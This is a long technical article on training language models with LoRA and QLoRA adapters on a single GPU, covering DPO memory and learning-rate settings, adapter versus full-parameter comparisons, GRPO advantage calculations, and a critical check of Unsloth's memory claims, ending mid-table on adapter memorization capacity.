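If DPO continues training an adapter from supervised fine-tuning, switching that adapter off to get the reference model would bring back the model from before the fine-tuning. Hugging Face defines the default reference as the model's state just before DPO starts, so the program must keep a frozen copy of the earlier adapter, or the user must first merge that adapter into the base model and accept any loss from the merge.

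The reference run takes less time than the policy run because it needs no gradients. TRL can compute all the reference scores once, before training. It goes through the data three times by default, so this replaces three reference runs per pair with one.

After the two runs, the program computes the loss and the adapter's gradients. TRL cuts each text, prompt included, at 1,024 tokens by default, so a pair has at most 2,048 tokens, the length used in the earlier estimate of a little over 9 GB for this model. The reference run's output scores can take as much as another 1.2 GB if the program holds them as 32-bit numbers while the policy's are still in memory. For a card that is still too small, Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* lists other ways to save memory, such as moving activations to the computer's ordinary memory, which slows training somewhat.

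One pair gives a noisy estimate of the right correction, and a card with 16 GB may not hold many pairs at once. So the program processes the pairs one at a time, adds up their gradients, and updates the adapter only after several of them. When memory runs out, Hugging Face's *Quickstart* suggests processing one example at a time and updating after every eight. This gives nearly the same result as a real batch of eight but uses only as much memory as a single pair. The 7B model with the falling log-probabilities used 64 pairs per update, spread over eight GPUs. One card could do the same by accumulating gradients over sixteen groups of four pairs, but it would take roughly eight times as long.

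When training ends, TRL saves only the adapter. Hugging Face puts the file at a few megabytes, but the size depends on the rank and on which layers the adapter covers. For Qwen3-8B at rank 32, stored in 32-bit numbers, the file would be about 61 MB if the adapter covers two weight matrices per layer and 350 MB if it covers seven.

DPO suits a single card mainly because the model generates no text during training, so it doesn't need the cache that GRPO uses for generation. The training texts already exist, so the GPU can process all the tokens of a text in parallel. Memory use is also predictable, because the length limit caps the size of every pair. The drawbacks are that the model gets no feedback on answers it would write itself, and that somebody has to supply the pairs.

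### Learning rates and other settings

For DPO, Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for full-parameter training and $5\times10^{-6}$ with LoRA, which is ten times higher because the adapter has so few parameters. Both are a fortieth of its rates for supervised fine-tuning. In the newer *DPO Trainer* documentation, the suggested rate for adapters is about $10^{-5}$, but the trainer's default is $10^{-6}$. The shortest adapter example there uses the default, so anyone who copies it trains at a fifth of the earlier LoRA suggestion and about a tenth of the newer one.

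The adapter settings are no more consistent. Hugging Face recommends an $\alpha$ of twice the rank, while its main examples use rank 32 with an $\alpha$ of 16, which makes the adapter act a quarter as strongly. Three recent papers that trained adapters with DPO, *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), *OI-Bench* (2026) and *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), also made quite different choices:

| Paper | Rank | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/r$ | Matrices adapted per layer |
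|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Alignment* | 16 | 32 | 2 | 4 (attention) |
| *OI-Bench* | 64 | 16 | 0.25 | 7 |
| *Less Data, Better Alignment* | 16 | 32 | 2 | 7 |

*Hierarchical Alignment* trained 7B and 8B models on 10,000 pairs with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. *Less Data, Better Alignment* used $5\times10^{-5}$, a hundred times Hugging Face's figure for full-parameter training. Of the three papers, only *OI-Bench* reports a single-card run, which used a professional RTX A6000 with 16-bit weights and activation checkpointing.

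### Adapters against full-parameter DPO

Few published experiments compare full-parameter DPO with QLoRA DPO while holding the starting model, data and tuning effort constant. The best-known pair of models comes from Hugging Face's alignment handbook, a collection of training recipes. Both are versions of Zephyr, a chatbot made from Mistral 7B by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of answers rated by GPT-4. *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* states that the full-parameter recipe requires eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while its QLoRA commands start a single process.

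The two recipes produced similar scores. On held-out pairs, the QLoRA model gave the preferred answer the higher implied reward 74.2 percent of the time. The full-parameter model, alignment-handbook's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, did so 75.4 percent of the time at the last logged step. Its validation loss was also lower. But an independent user called statking trained both versions too, and got the opposite order:

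| Run | Validation loss | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| alignment-handbook, QLoRA | 0.547 | 0.66 |
| alignment-handbook, full-parameter | 0.505 | 1.02 |
| statking, in *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* | 0.493 | 1.01 |
| statking, in *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* | 0.526 | 0.82 |

The two QLoRA runs differ from each other in validation loss by more than either differs from its full-parameter partner. The reruns may not have used the same settings as the originals. The official pair was not matched either, because the QLoRA run started from a supervised model trained with QLoRA and the full-parameter run from a fully trained one. Their batch sizes also differed, at 64 for QLoRA against the 128 reported in Featherless' *Zephyr-7B-DPO-Full* (2023). Validation loss measures how well a model separates pairs, relative to its own starting point, and is little direct evidence of the quality of the answers it writes.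 These four runs rule out a large, reliable penalty for QLoRA in this recipe, but they can't confirm or rule out a difference of a point or two.

Label errors and software bugs can also change such scores. After Zephyr's release, another team found a few thousand wrong labels in UltraFeedback, and a bug in TRL had been ending supervised training early. With both fixed, one pass through the data at $\beta = 0.01$ did about as well as three passes at 0.1 had before.

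Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, ran a more controlled comparison on a much smaller model. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. After supervised fine-tuning, full-parameter training reached 89.87 percent accuracy and a rank-8 adapter 87.70. DPO by the same methods raised the scores to 90.05 and 88.48, narrowing the gap from 2.2 points to 1.6. The figures come from single runs.

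Their experiment also barely tests preference training. They left the reference model out of the loss and used the right label as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. With only two labels, and scores $a$ for the right one and $b$ for the wrong one, ordinary classification minimizes $-\log\sigma(a-b)$. Their version of DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta(a-b))$ with $\beta = 0.2$. That is the same loss with the scores scaled down, which would explain why DPO without any supervised stage came within half a point of supervised training. The experiment is decent evidence that adapters make a small model somewhat less accurate at classification, but it doesn't show how much quality they lose when a chatbot learns to write better answers.

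Much of the other recent work has no full-parameter run for comparison, sometimes for lack of memory. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used LoRA so that DPO on the 350-million-parameter OPT-350M would fit on a Google Colab GPU, and even then trained for one pass through the data instead of two. By the 12-byte rule, full-parameter training of that model needs only about 4 GB before activations, so it might have fit with smaller batches. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) compared LoRA and QLoRA versions of DPO and two related methods, ORPO and KTO, at classifying interview transcripts by signs of anxiety and depression. Results varied more with the choice among the three methods than with whether a preference stage was added, but the study included no full-parameter preference models.

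Others use adapters even when they have large machines. *Less Data, Better Alignment* used LoRA for every preference method it compared, on eight 80 GB GPUs, the hardware the Zephyr recipe requires for full-parameter training of a 7B model. An experiment like this can't show whether one preference method works better than another only with an adapter.

### Adapters in RLHF with a reward model

PPO, the older and heavier form of RLHF, has better comparisons of adapter and full training, though only one of the two main studies trained both versions itself. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) applied PPO to LLaMA 7B with a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers. This took two A100 GPUs, while full-parameter training with the AlpacaFarm library took eight. Language models acting as judges preferred the adapter-trained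 model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5 percent of the time, against 46.7 percent for AlpacaFarm's published fully trained model and 37.0 percent for the supervised model that both started from.

Sun and colleagues lacked the resources for the full-parameter run, so they compared their adapter with a model that others had trained. They also trained for 100 steps, against the equivalent of 40 for the other model. The adapter's 0.8-point lead is therefore decent evidence that adapters were not much worse, but only weak evidence that they are better. Wrongly setting $\alpha$ to 1 instead of 64 had a much larger effect, lowering the win rate by about six points.

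They also found that removing the penalty for straying from the reference model did no harm, with a win rate of 48.2 percent. They attribute this to the adapter, which already keeps the model close to its starting point because most of the weights cannot change. PPO made the model's answers less factual, but training with LoRA largely avoided this. They did no full-parameter run of their own, so they could not check whether the penalty matters more when every weight can change.

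Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained both adapter and full-parameter versions at Google, on three sizes of PaLM 2 and on Gemini Pro. Using an adapter hardly changed the accuracy of reward models. On the largest PaLM 2 model they tested (S), a rank-1 adapter came within 2.3 points of full-parameter accuracy on all four datasets, and adapters of ranks 4 and 8 beat full-parameter accuracy on one or two of them.

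For the reinforcement learning itself, each pair of runs used the same reward model, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers. The table gives the share of answers that the judge rated harmless, the share of Reddit summaries that beat a baseline, and the share of correct actions in operating a phone:

| Model | Training | Harmless | Summaries | Phone actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | Full-parameter | 96.6 | 87.0 | 81.6 |
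| PaLM 2 S | LoRA, rank 16 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| PaLM 2 XS | Full-parameter | 96.1 | 77.7 | 52.4 |
| PaLM 2 XS | LoRA, rank 16 | 97.4 | 79.5 | 69.4 |
| PaLM 2 XXS | Full-parameter | 96.6 | 48.4 | 11.7 |
| PaLM 2 XXS | LoRA, rank 16 | 96.6 | 31.7 | 14.6 |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that adapters match full-parameter training on large models and fall marginally short on the smallest. On summaries, however, the smallest model lost 17 points, which is more than marginal. On phone actions, adapters won at every size, by 17 points on the XS model, which suggests that full-parameter training went badly there. Gemini Pro, tested on questions about images, gained 5.5 points of accuracy from full-parameter training and at most 3.9 from an adapter, at rank 32. The overall conclusion holds for most of the text tasks, but not for every task, even with a large model.

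Peak memory in the reinforcement learning stage fell only to between 73 and 80 percent of the full-parameter figure, partly because RLHF also has to hold extra models, such as the reward model, in memory. TRL can avoid this by extending the reference shortcut to use one frozen model with several adapters, including one for the policy and another that turns the same weights into the reward model. Hugging Face labels this feature experimental and has not extensively tested whether such training converges.

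## Unsloth: GRPO on a consumer card

Unlike DPO, GRPO requires the model to generate several answers to each prompt during training, so a single card has to hold both the training process and a fast text generator. Unsloth is an open-source library that tries to fit both onto a consumer card. Daniel and Michael Han founded it, and its blog goes back to December 2023. The library replaces parts of TRL's trainers with its own code, so users write nearly the same script as for TRL.

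Unsloth (2025) announced GRPO support on 6 February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B with adapters took 7 GB of VRAM. Unsloth compared this with TinyZero, which had reproduced R1-style reasoning on two A100s with 160 GB between them. Unsloth first gave the size of TinyZero's model as 1.5 billion parameters, but its current guide gives 3 billion, so part of the difference in memory probably came from the larger model. Two weeks after the announcement, Unsloth lowered its minimum to 5 GB, which is still the figure in its *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Guide* for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

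Users no longer have to write any code. Unsloth Studio, now in beta, is a web interface that trains and runs models on the user's own machine, and Unsloth (2026) released a desktop app in August. The July releases had added support for AMD graphics cards and made GRPO 1.3 times as fast. Releasebot's *Unsloth Release Notes* (2026) lists the later changes. Since October, Unsloth has been able to train up to four compatible queued adapters together. In November it cut the time for asynchronous GRPO, in which generation and training overlap, by 40 percent. It also doubled the speed of rollouts on Strix Halo, an AMD chip for laptops and small desktops. The release of 4 December lets users train adapters directly on GGUF files, the compressed format that many people download to run models at home.

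### One right answer in eight

For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives this formula for the *advantage* of answer $i$, its standing relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem. One is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125, and the standard deviation is

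$$\sqrt{\frac{0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2}{8}} = 0.331.$$

The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38. (A program that divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root gets +2.47 and −0.35.) The eight advantages add up to zero. When most answers are correct, the pattern reverses, and the few wrong answers get the strong push:

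| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. Training programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes all the advantages zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even though the GPU has spent time writing eight answers. TRL logs the share of such groups. A problem the model solves 95 percent of the time produces all-right groups as often as a problem it solves 5 percent of the time produces all-wrong ones. The model therefore learns fastest from problems it solves some of the time.

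The advantages enter the loss as weights on the tokens of each answer. Leaving out optional terms, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t} \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{[\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})]_{\text{fixed}}}\,A_i,$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$, $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the group. The denominator has the same value as the numerator, but the program treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The fraction is therefore always 1, while its gradient is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$. In the example, one update pushes up the log-probability of every token in the correct answer with a weight of 2.65 and pushes down the tokens of the other seven with a weight of 0.38. A mistaken step inside the correct answer gets the same upward push as the good steps around it.

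Unsloth's *Long-context GRPO* (2025) describes an experiment in which the developers stopped treating the fraction's denominator as a constant. Training broke, as calculus predicts. If the denominator changes along with the numerator, the fraction is 1 whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero and the rewards no longer affect the model. The developers had suspected a fault in the software that computes gradients.

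The original GRPO loss also includes a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for straying from the reference model. TRL and Unsloth now set $\beta$ to zero by default. According to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, the program then loads no reference model, which saves memory.

### What the standard deviation does to partial rewards

Hugging Face warns that dividing by the standard deviation may bias training according to how hard each question is. In the worked example, without the division, the absolute advantages add up to 1.75 in a group with one correct answer and 4 in a group with four, so the lopsided group has 44 percent of the influence of the balanced one. With the division, the totals are 5.3 and 8, which raises that figure to 66 percent, so very hard and very easy questions count for more than they otherwise would. Both libraries divide by default but let the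 user switch the division off or use the standard deviation of the whole batch.

The division also removes the scale of the rewards. If seven answers earn 0 and one earns 0.5, the last one still gets +2.65. This matters because people seldom reward correctness alone. Unsloth's example notebooks for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, use five reward functions. One checks the answer, one encourages whole-number answers, and three check for the requested layout. When all eight answers are wrong and only one has the right layout, that answer gets as strong a push as a correct one would have.

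A rising reward curve early in a run may mean only that the model has learned the output format. Unsloth's guide says that GRPO tends to learn formatting by default, and recommends some fine-tuning beforehand to teach the format first. Plotting the correctness reward separately helps show whether the answers are also improving, and both libraries make this possible by logging each reward function.

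### From 510.8 GB to 54.3 GB

Unsloth's best-known claim is that it does GRPO with 90 percent less memory than other software. Its 2025 post supports this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, with eight answers per prompt and up to 20K tokens per answer:

| Memory | Standard setup (TRL) | Unsloth |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 414 GB | 42 GB |
| Output scores for the loss | 78.3 GB | 9.8 GB |
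| Second copy of the model, for generation | 16 GB | 0 GB |
| Generation cache | 2.5 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Total | 510.8 GB | 54.3 GB |

**Output scores.** At every token, Llama 3.1 8B produces 128,256 output scores, one per vocabulary entry. The standard setup holds two full sets, one from the model in training and one from the reference model. At 2 bytes per score this is

$$2 \times 2 \times 8 \times 20{,}480 \times 128{,}256 = 84.1 \text{ billion bytes},$$

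or 78.3 GB if a gigabyte is 1,024³ bytes and 20K means 20,480 tokens, as Unsloth evidently counts.

The loss uses only one number per token, the log-probability of the token that the model wrote. To get it, the program takes that token's score and subtracts the logarithm of a sum over all 128,256 scores. It can do this for one piece of text, keep the results, discard the scores and move on to the next piece. It recomputes each piece when it needs the gradients. Apart from these numbers, it stores only the output of the model's last layer between pieces, which has 4,096 numbers per token, or 1.25 GB for all eight answers. Unsloth credits the idea to the PyTorch developer Horace He. Processing one answer at a time instead of all eight reduces the memory for the scores from 78.3 GB to 9.8 GB.

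Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning GRPO with 7x Longer Context*, from January 2026, takes this further by also cutting each answer into pieces. It estimates that the scores for a batch of four answers, with 8,192 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000, take about 3.3 GB. Its formula multiplies these three numbers and divides by 1,024³, which gives 3.9 rather than 3.3 and leaves out the bytes per score. The scores actually take 7.8 GB at 2 bytes each and 15.6 GB at 4 bytes, the precision to which Unsloth's code converts them. Processing the four answers separately, in four pieces each, reduces the 15.6 GB to about 1 GB, compared with the 0.207 GB that Unsloth gives. The sixteenfold reduction is right, but the saving is about 14.6 GB, several times larger than Unsloth's figures suggest.

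The largest saving in the table, 372 GB, comes from combining activation checkpointing with moving the few remaining activations to the computer's RAM. The copying runs alongside the GPU's other work, and Unsloth puts the slowdown at 1 percent.

The 414 GB needs more scrutiny. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so keeping one activation per layer for a 20,480-token answer takes

$$32 \times 20{,}480 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 5 \text{ GB},$$

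or 40 GB for eight answers. Recomputing a layer needs perhaps another 13 GB of working space, if the 414 GB divides evenly among the layers. Ordinary checkpointing, which TRL users have too, would therefore reduce 414 GB to somewhere around 53 GB without moving anything off the card. The standard setup in the table looks like a run with checkpointing switched off. The current guide repeats the table but gives the saving from this step as 52 GB, which is one-eighth of 414 GB and does not fit the difference between the two columns.

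Most GRPO programs generate answers with vLLM, a separate open-source program, because the training software generates text slowly. Unsloth reports that vLLM speeds up generation by as much as eleven times. A straightforward setup loads the model twice, once for vLLM and once for training, and at 16 bits the second copy of an 8B model takes 16 GB. Unsloth lets both programs share one copy of the weights in memory. On a small card, where the weights are stored in 4 bits as in QLoRA, this saves only about 5 GB for the same model.

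Two programs can also compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, because they round and order their arithmetic differently. The model then learns from answers generated by a slightly different version of itself, which can make training unstable. TRL and Unsloth correct for this by weighting tokens by the ratio of the two probabilities, and Unsloth caps the weight at 2 so that a few tokens with large ratios cannot dominate an update.

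The generation cache figure is the same in both columns and is too low, because it assumes that vLLM generates one answer at a time. Unsloth notes that generating all eight together would take 20 GB, which would raise Unsloth's total to about 72 GB.

### Taking turns with the same memory

The table dates from February 2025, and Unsloth has since found another large memory saving. Generation and training alternate, and the card needs the cache only during generation and the activations and gradients only during training. A setup that reserves space for both leaves half of that space idle at any moment.

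Unsloth's *Memory Efficient RL*, from September 2025, describes a feature called Standby that deletes the generation cache when training begins and reuses its space. On an 80 GB card with an 8B model in 16-bit form, the shared weights take 16 GB, and generation and training take turns using the other 64 GB. Under the older fixed split, each had 32 GB. Standby raised the maximum text length from 42,000 to 47,500 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B in 4-bit form, and from 3,600 to 6,144 tokens for Qwen3-32B in 16-bit form.

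The measurements on a small card are more useful to a single user. Unsloth trained Qwen3 4B on a T4, an older 16 GB card that Google's Colab service offers free, with two answers per prompt. Without Standby, the run worked only after the developers cut vLLM's share of the memory to 70 percent, and it finished 28 steps in 39 minutes. With Standby and a 95 percent share, it finished 40 steps in 40 minutes. At the same 70 percent share, Standby saved about 2 GB but barely changed the speed (29 steps in 40 minutes), so the speedup came from the extra memory for generation.

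### Ninety percent less than what?

All these GRPO figures come from Unsloth. No graphics card has 510.8 GB of memory, so that total can't have been measured on one, and several of its lines are plainly calculations. If TRL had used ordinary checkpointing, by the estimate above, its total would have been about 150 GB and the saving about 64 percent. If both sides had also left out the reference model, as both now do by default, the memory for output scores would have halved and the saving would have been about 55 percent. These numbers are rough because Unsloth doesn't say how it arrived at the 414 GB, but both savings are far below 90 percent.

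TRL has also changed. Its currently documented version runs vLLM on the training GPU by default and has a sleep mode that moves vLLM's weights and cache off the card during the training step. This does much of what Standby does, but TRL has to copy the weights back and forth, while Unsloth shares them. Dirhoussi (2026), in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*, reports that TRL can now train an adapter while separate machines generate the answers, with only the adapter, a few megabytes at rank 1, sent between them. In January 2026, Unsloth compared itself with a stronger baseline, Hugging Face's software with all its memory optimizations switched on, including chunked output scores, and still claimed contexts about seven times longer.

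The techniques are sound, and other software has them. *torchtune* (2026), which describes a training library for PyTorch, tested similar techniques on a 32B Qwen model spread over eight H100s. Activation checkpointing reduced memory from 67.8 to 42.9 GB per GPU and reduced speed by 13 percent. A loss that avoids holding all the output scores at once saved another 4.5 GB and reduced speed by 2 percent.

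Outside tests of Unsloth cover supervised training, not GRPO. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to specialize a Llama model in statistics, found in preliminary tests that Unsloth used 20 to 30 percent less memory than the standard Hugging Face trainer and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The speed matches what Unsloth advertises, but the memory saving is well under half of the 70 percent it usually quotes. Spheron, which rents out GPUs and has no obvious stake in which library wins, timed QLoRA on Llama 3.1 8B with a 40 GB A100 in *axolotl vs unsloth vs torchtune*. Unsloth took 3.2 hours, torchtune 4.7 and Axolotl 5.8.

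*Chronicals* (2026), however, presents a competing framework and claims 3.51 times the speed of Unsloth on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. It excluded one very fast Unsloth run because the gradients were zero, meaning that the model was not learning, so it is worth checking that a fast run is really training. But this is a framework's own benchmark against its competitor on a very small model, which makes it weak evidence about an 8B model on a home card. NVIDIA also publishes figures for Unsloth (twice the speed, 70 percent less memory), but it attributes them to Unsloth's benchmarks, so they are not a second measurement.

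Unsloth's best-documented comparison of its own is in its *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide*, from November 2026. Inkling 2 Mini is a 26B model from Thinking Machines Lab. On an A100, one supervised QLoRA step took 9.1 seconds in Unsloth and 16.5 in Hugging Face's software, and peak memory was 29.4 GB compared with 58.3 GB. Inkling keeps most of its weights in an unusual shape that the bitsandbytes library does not round to 4 bits, so the model alone took 47.8 GB in the Hugging Face run and 14.5 GB in Unsloth, a difference that more than accounts for the gap in peak memory. The saving is real for users of this model, but it should not carry over to Llama or Qwen3-8B, whose weights bitsandbytes rounds without trouble.

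Published memory requirements can also be too low for some users. In a GitHub bug report, *OOM for GPT OSS 120b on 183GB of VRAM (B200)* (2025), a user could not run GRPO on a card with about 180 GB of memory, even with texts of only 4K tokens. Unsloth's documentation gave 140 GB as enough.

### Hours, and the models that fit

Generating answers takes most of the time in a GRPO run. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) notes that a 32B model can take hours to generate a single batch of 32K-token answers.

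Unsloth advises waiting at least 300 steps for the reward to rise, and sometimes 1,000 or more. It suggests at least 12 hours of training for decent results and at least 500 example problems. The developers called the results of their one-hour Colab demonstration subpar.

If each of 300 steps has eight answers of 1,000 tokens, the model writes 2.4 million tokens. Unsloth reports speeds of about 300 tokens per second on a free T4 and 4,000 on a 40 GB A100, the A100 figure being for a 3B model. At those speeds, generation alone would take 2.2 hours on the T4 and 10 minutes on the A100. With answers of 20,480 tokens, it would take 46 hours and 3.4 hours. The measured Qwen3 4B run took about a minute per step, so 300 steps would need five hours, and it wrote only two answers per prompt. If that model solved a problem 5 percent of the time, about nine in ten pairs of answers would contain no correct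 one.

These runs are also small. At one problem per step, 300 steps cover 300 problems, while Hugging Face's introductory GRPO example trains a half-billion-parameter model on about 103,000 maths problems, which takes roughly a day on eight GPUs.

Unsloth's rule of thumb for 4-bit training is one gigabyte of VRAM per billion parameters, with more for long texts, and at least four times as much for adapters on 16-bit weights. It puts the limit for a 15 GB card at about 17 billion parameters and advises against models below 1.5 billion, which may not learn to write out their reasoning.

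The length of the answers matters as much as the size of the model. For Llama 3.1 8B in 4-bit form, with a rank-32 adapter and eight answers per prompt, the main items come to roughly this:

| Memory in GB | Answers of 2,048 tokens | Answers of 20,480 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, adapter, gradients and optimizer | 5 | 5 |
| Cache for writing eight answers at once | 2 | 20 |
| Activations and output scores for training on one answer | 1.5 | 15 |

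If generation and training use the memory in turn, the short answers need about 7 GB and the long ones about 25 GB, not counting working memory. The short answers fit on an ordinary gaming card, but the long ones need slightly more than a 24 GB card has. Users can fit longer answers by generating fewer at a time, which is slower, or by storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16. Unsloth reports reaching 32K tokens on a 24 GB card with an 8B Qwen model that also reads images, and 20K with gpt-oss, OpenAI's 20B open-weight model.

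Unsloth offers little evidence that such runs improve a model. Its main example is Phi-4, a 14B Microsoft model, after 100 steps of GRPO, a third of the minimum that Unsloth itself recommends. On a single test question, the trained version wrote out its reasoning and got the right answer, while the original did neither. Unsloth's promise of "no accuracy loss" means only that computing scores in pieces or moving activations to ordinary memory gives the same numbers as methods that use more GPU memory. It does not cover the quality lost by training an adapter on top of 4-bit weights instead of training all the model's parameters.

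## LoRA Without Regret: the case that adapters lose nothing

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, makes the strongest case that a model can learn as much from adapter training as from full-parameter training. They compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each condition, because a shared rate would have favoured one method.

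The supervised fine-tuning experiments used Tulu 3, a collection of answers to instructions, and OpenThoughts 3, a collection of worked reasoning. The measure was loss, or how well the model predicts the example answers. High-rank adapters and full-parameter training followed nearly the same curve, with loss falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed it at first, then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. On a 1B model, high-rank adapters beat full-parameter training on one dataset and lost to it on the other, which may be chance.

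Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* turns this into a rough rule that, in supervised training, the adapter should have at least as many parameters as the example answers have tokens. A rank-32 adapter on Qwen3-8B has 87 million parameters, so it would be enough for 87,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Rank 4 would be enough for 10,000 such answers, about the number of conversations used to train Guanaco.

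For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a simple variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder problem set. They avoided Qwen models here because Alibaba had pretrained them on data that improves their maths, making it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak reward as full-parameter training, within the noise. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems, training progressed almost identically at every rank. Scores on AIME competition problems were also similar, and the models' reasoning grew longer in the same way.

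Thinking Machines Lab ran no DPO experiments and did not study 4-bit weights, so its results provide little evidence about two of the most common choices for training on a single GPU. Equal loss or reward also doesn't show that two models behave alike on questions outside the training task.

### Which layers, and how many examples at once

The match depends on adapting the feed-forward matrices. An attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward-only adapter of rank 128, although each had about 250 million parameters. Adapting both kinds of matrix was no better than adapting the feed-forward ones alone. The pattern held for Llama 3.1 8B and for a 30B Qwen3 *mixture-of-experts* model, which splits its feed-forward layers into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. It also held in reinforcement learning on MATH. Dettmers and colleagues also found attention-only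 adapters the weakest, but in their tests adapting both kinds was better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone.

One possible explanation applies to short runs, in which the weights barely move. The effect of training on one token on the model's prediction of another then depends on how well the two tokens' gradients align, summed over all the trained weights. The feed-forward matrices hold most of the weights, so they contribute most of that sum. An adapter that covers them learns much as the full model would, while one that leaves them out does not. This makes the attention-only examples in TRL's documentation a poor starting point.

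Adapters also did worse than full-parameter training when batches were large. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, the adapter's loss stayed higher, and raising the rank did not help. At a batch size of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank as training went on. Both methods did best with small batches, so this should seldom matter to someone training on one GPU.

### A learning rate ten times higher

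The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full-parameter training, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A sweep over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8, regardless of model width. According to Thinking Machines Lab, people who switch to an adapter but keep their old learning rate often conclude that adapters work badly.

The best learning rate hardly depends on the rank, changing by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ smaller products, one for each column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$. Each has the same expected first update, so dividing the sum by $r$ makes the expected first update the same at any rank. The early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers suspected a bug had made their program ignore the rank.

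It is unclear why the ratio should be ten. Thinking Machines Lab tried to derive it and got the model's width divided by $2\alpha$. For a width of 4,096 and the study's $\alpha$ of 32, that gives 64.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, trace the difference to how the adapter is initialized. When they reversed the usual initialization, putting random numbers in $B$ and zeros in $A$, and multiplied $BA$ by a constant that does not depend on the rank, the best learning rate for the adapter roughly matched the best one for full-parameter training on most of their models. One of those tests was GRPO with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The factor of ten therefore seems to come from the usual way of setting up an adapter rather than from low rank itself.

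Their result also lets someone search for a learning rate with an adapter on a cheap card, then use that rate for one full-parameter run on a larger machine. The search matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, where a rate that is too low only slows learning. In their GRPO runs, a badly chosen rate reduced the final reward and made the run take two to four times as long.

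### Counting bits

Thinking Machines Lab had predicted that small adapters would be enough for reinforcement learning, from an argument about how much information training supplies. It goes like this:

1. In methods like GRPO, the update from one rollout is a direction multiplied by the rollout's advantage. The direction comes from the model's own probabilities, so anything the update carries about the reward has to come through the advantage.
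2. If the reward is only right or wrong, one rollout supplies at most about one bit.
3. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits.
4. A neural network can store about two bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, enough for 6 million bits.
5. The adapter has far more room than it needs, so it should learn as well as the full model.

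The first two steps are a standard inequality from information theory. With $G$ for the update, $R$ for the unknown reward function and $\text{Adv}$ for the advantage,

$$I(G;R) \le H(\text{Adv}) \le \log_2 b,$$

where $I$ is the information that one carries about the other, $H$ is entropy in bits, and $b$ is the number of values the advantage can take. One bit is often generous. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, the entropy of a right-or-wrong reward is 0.29 bits, and if the model never solves it, the reward carries no information.

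Supervised training supplies much more information. A typical dataset has a loss of about one bit per token, so a 1,000-token answer can carry about 1,000 bits. DPO falls between the two. The label on each pair is a single bit, but the model did not write the answers, so training on them can also teach it what they contain. The one-bit limit therefore doesn't apply to DPO.

### How much an adapter can hold

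The two-bits-per-parameter figure came from models trained in full on synthetic data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the equivalent for adapters by training them to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens drawn from a set of 2,048. Each sequence carries exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorization.

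| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight of a small model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
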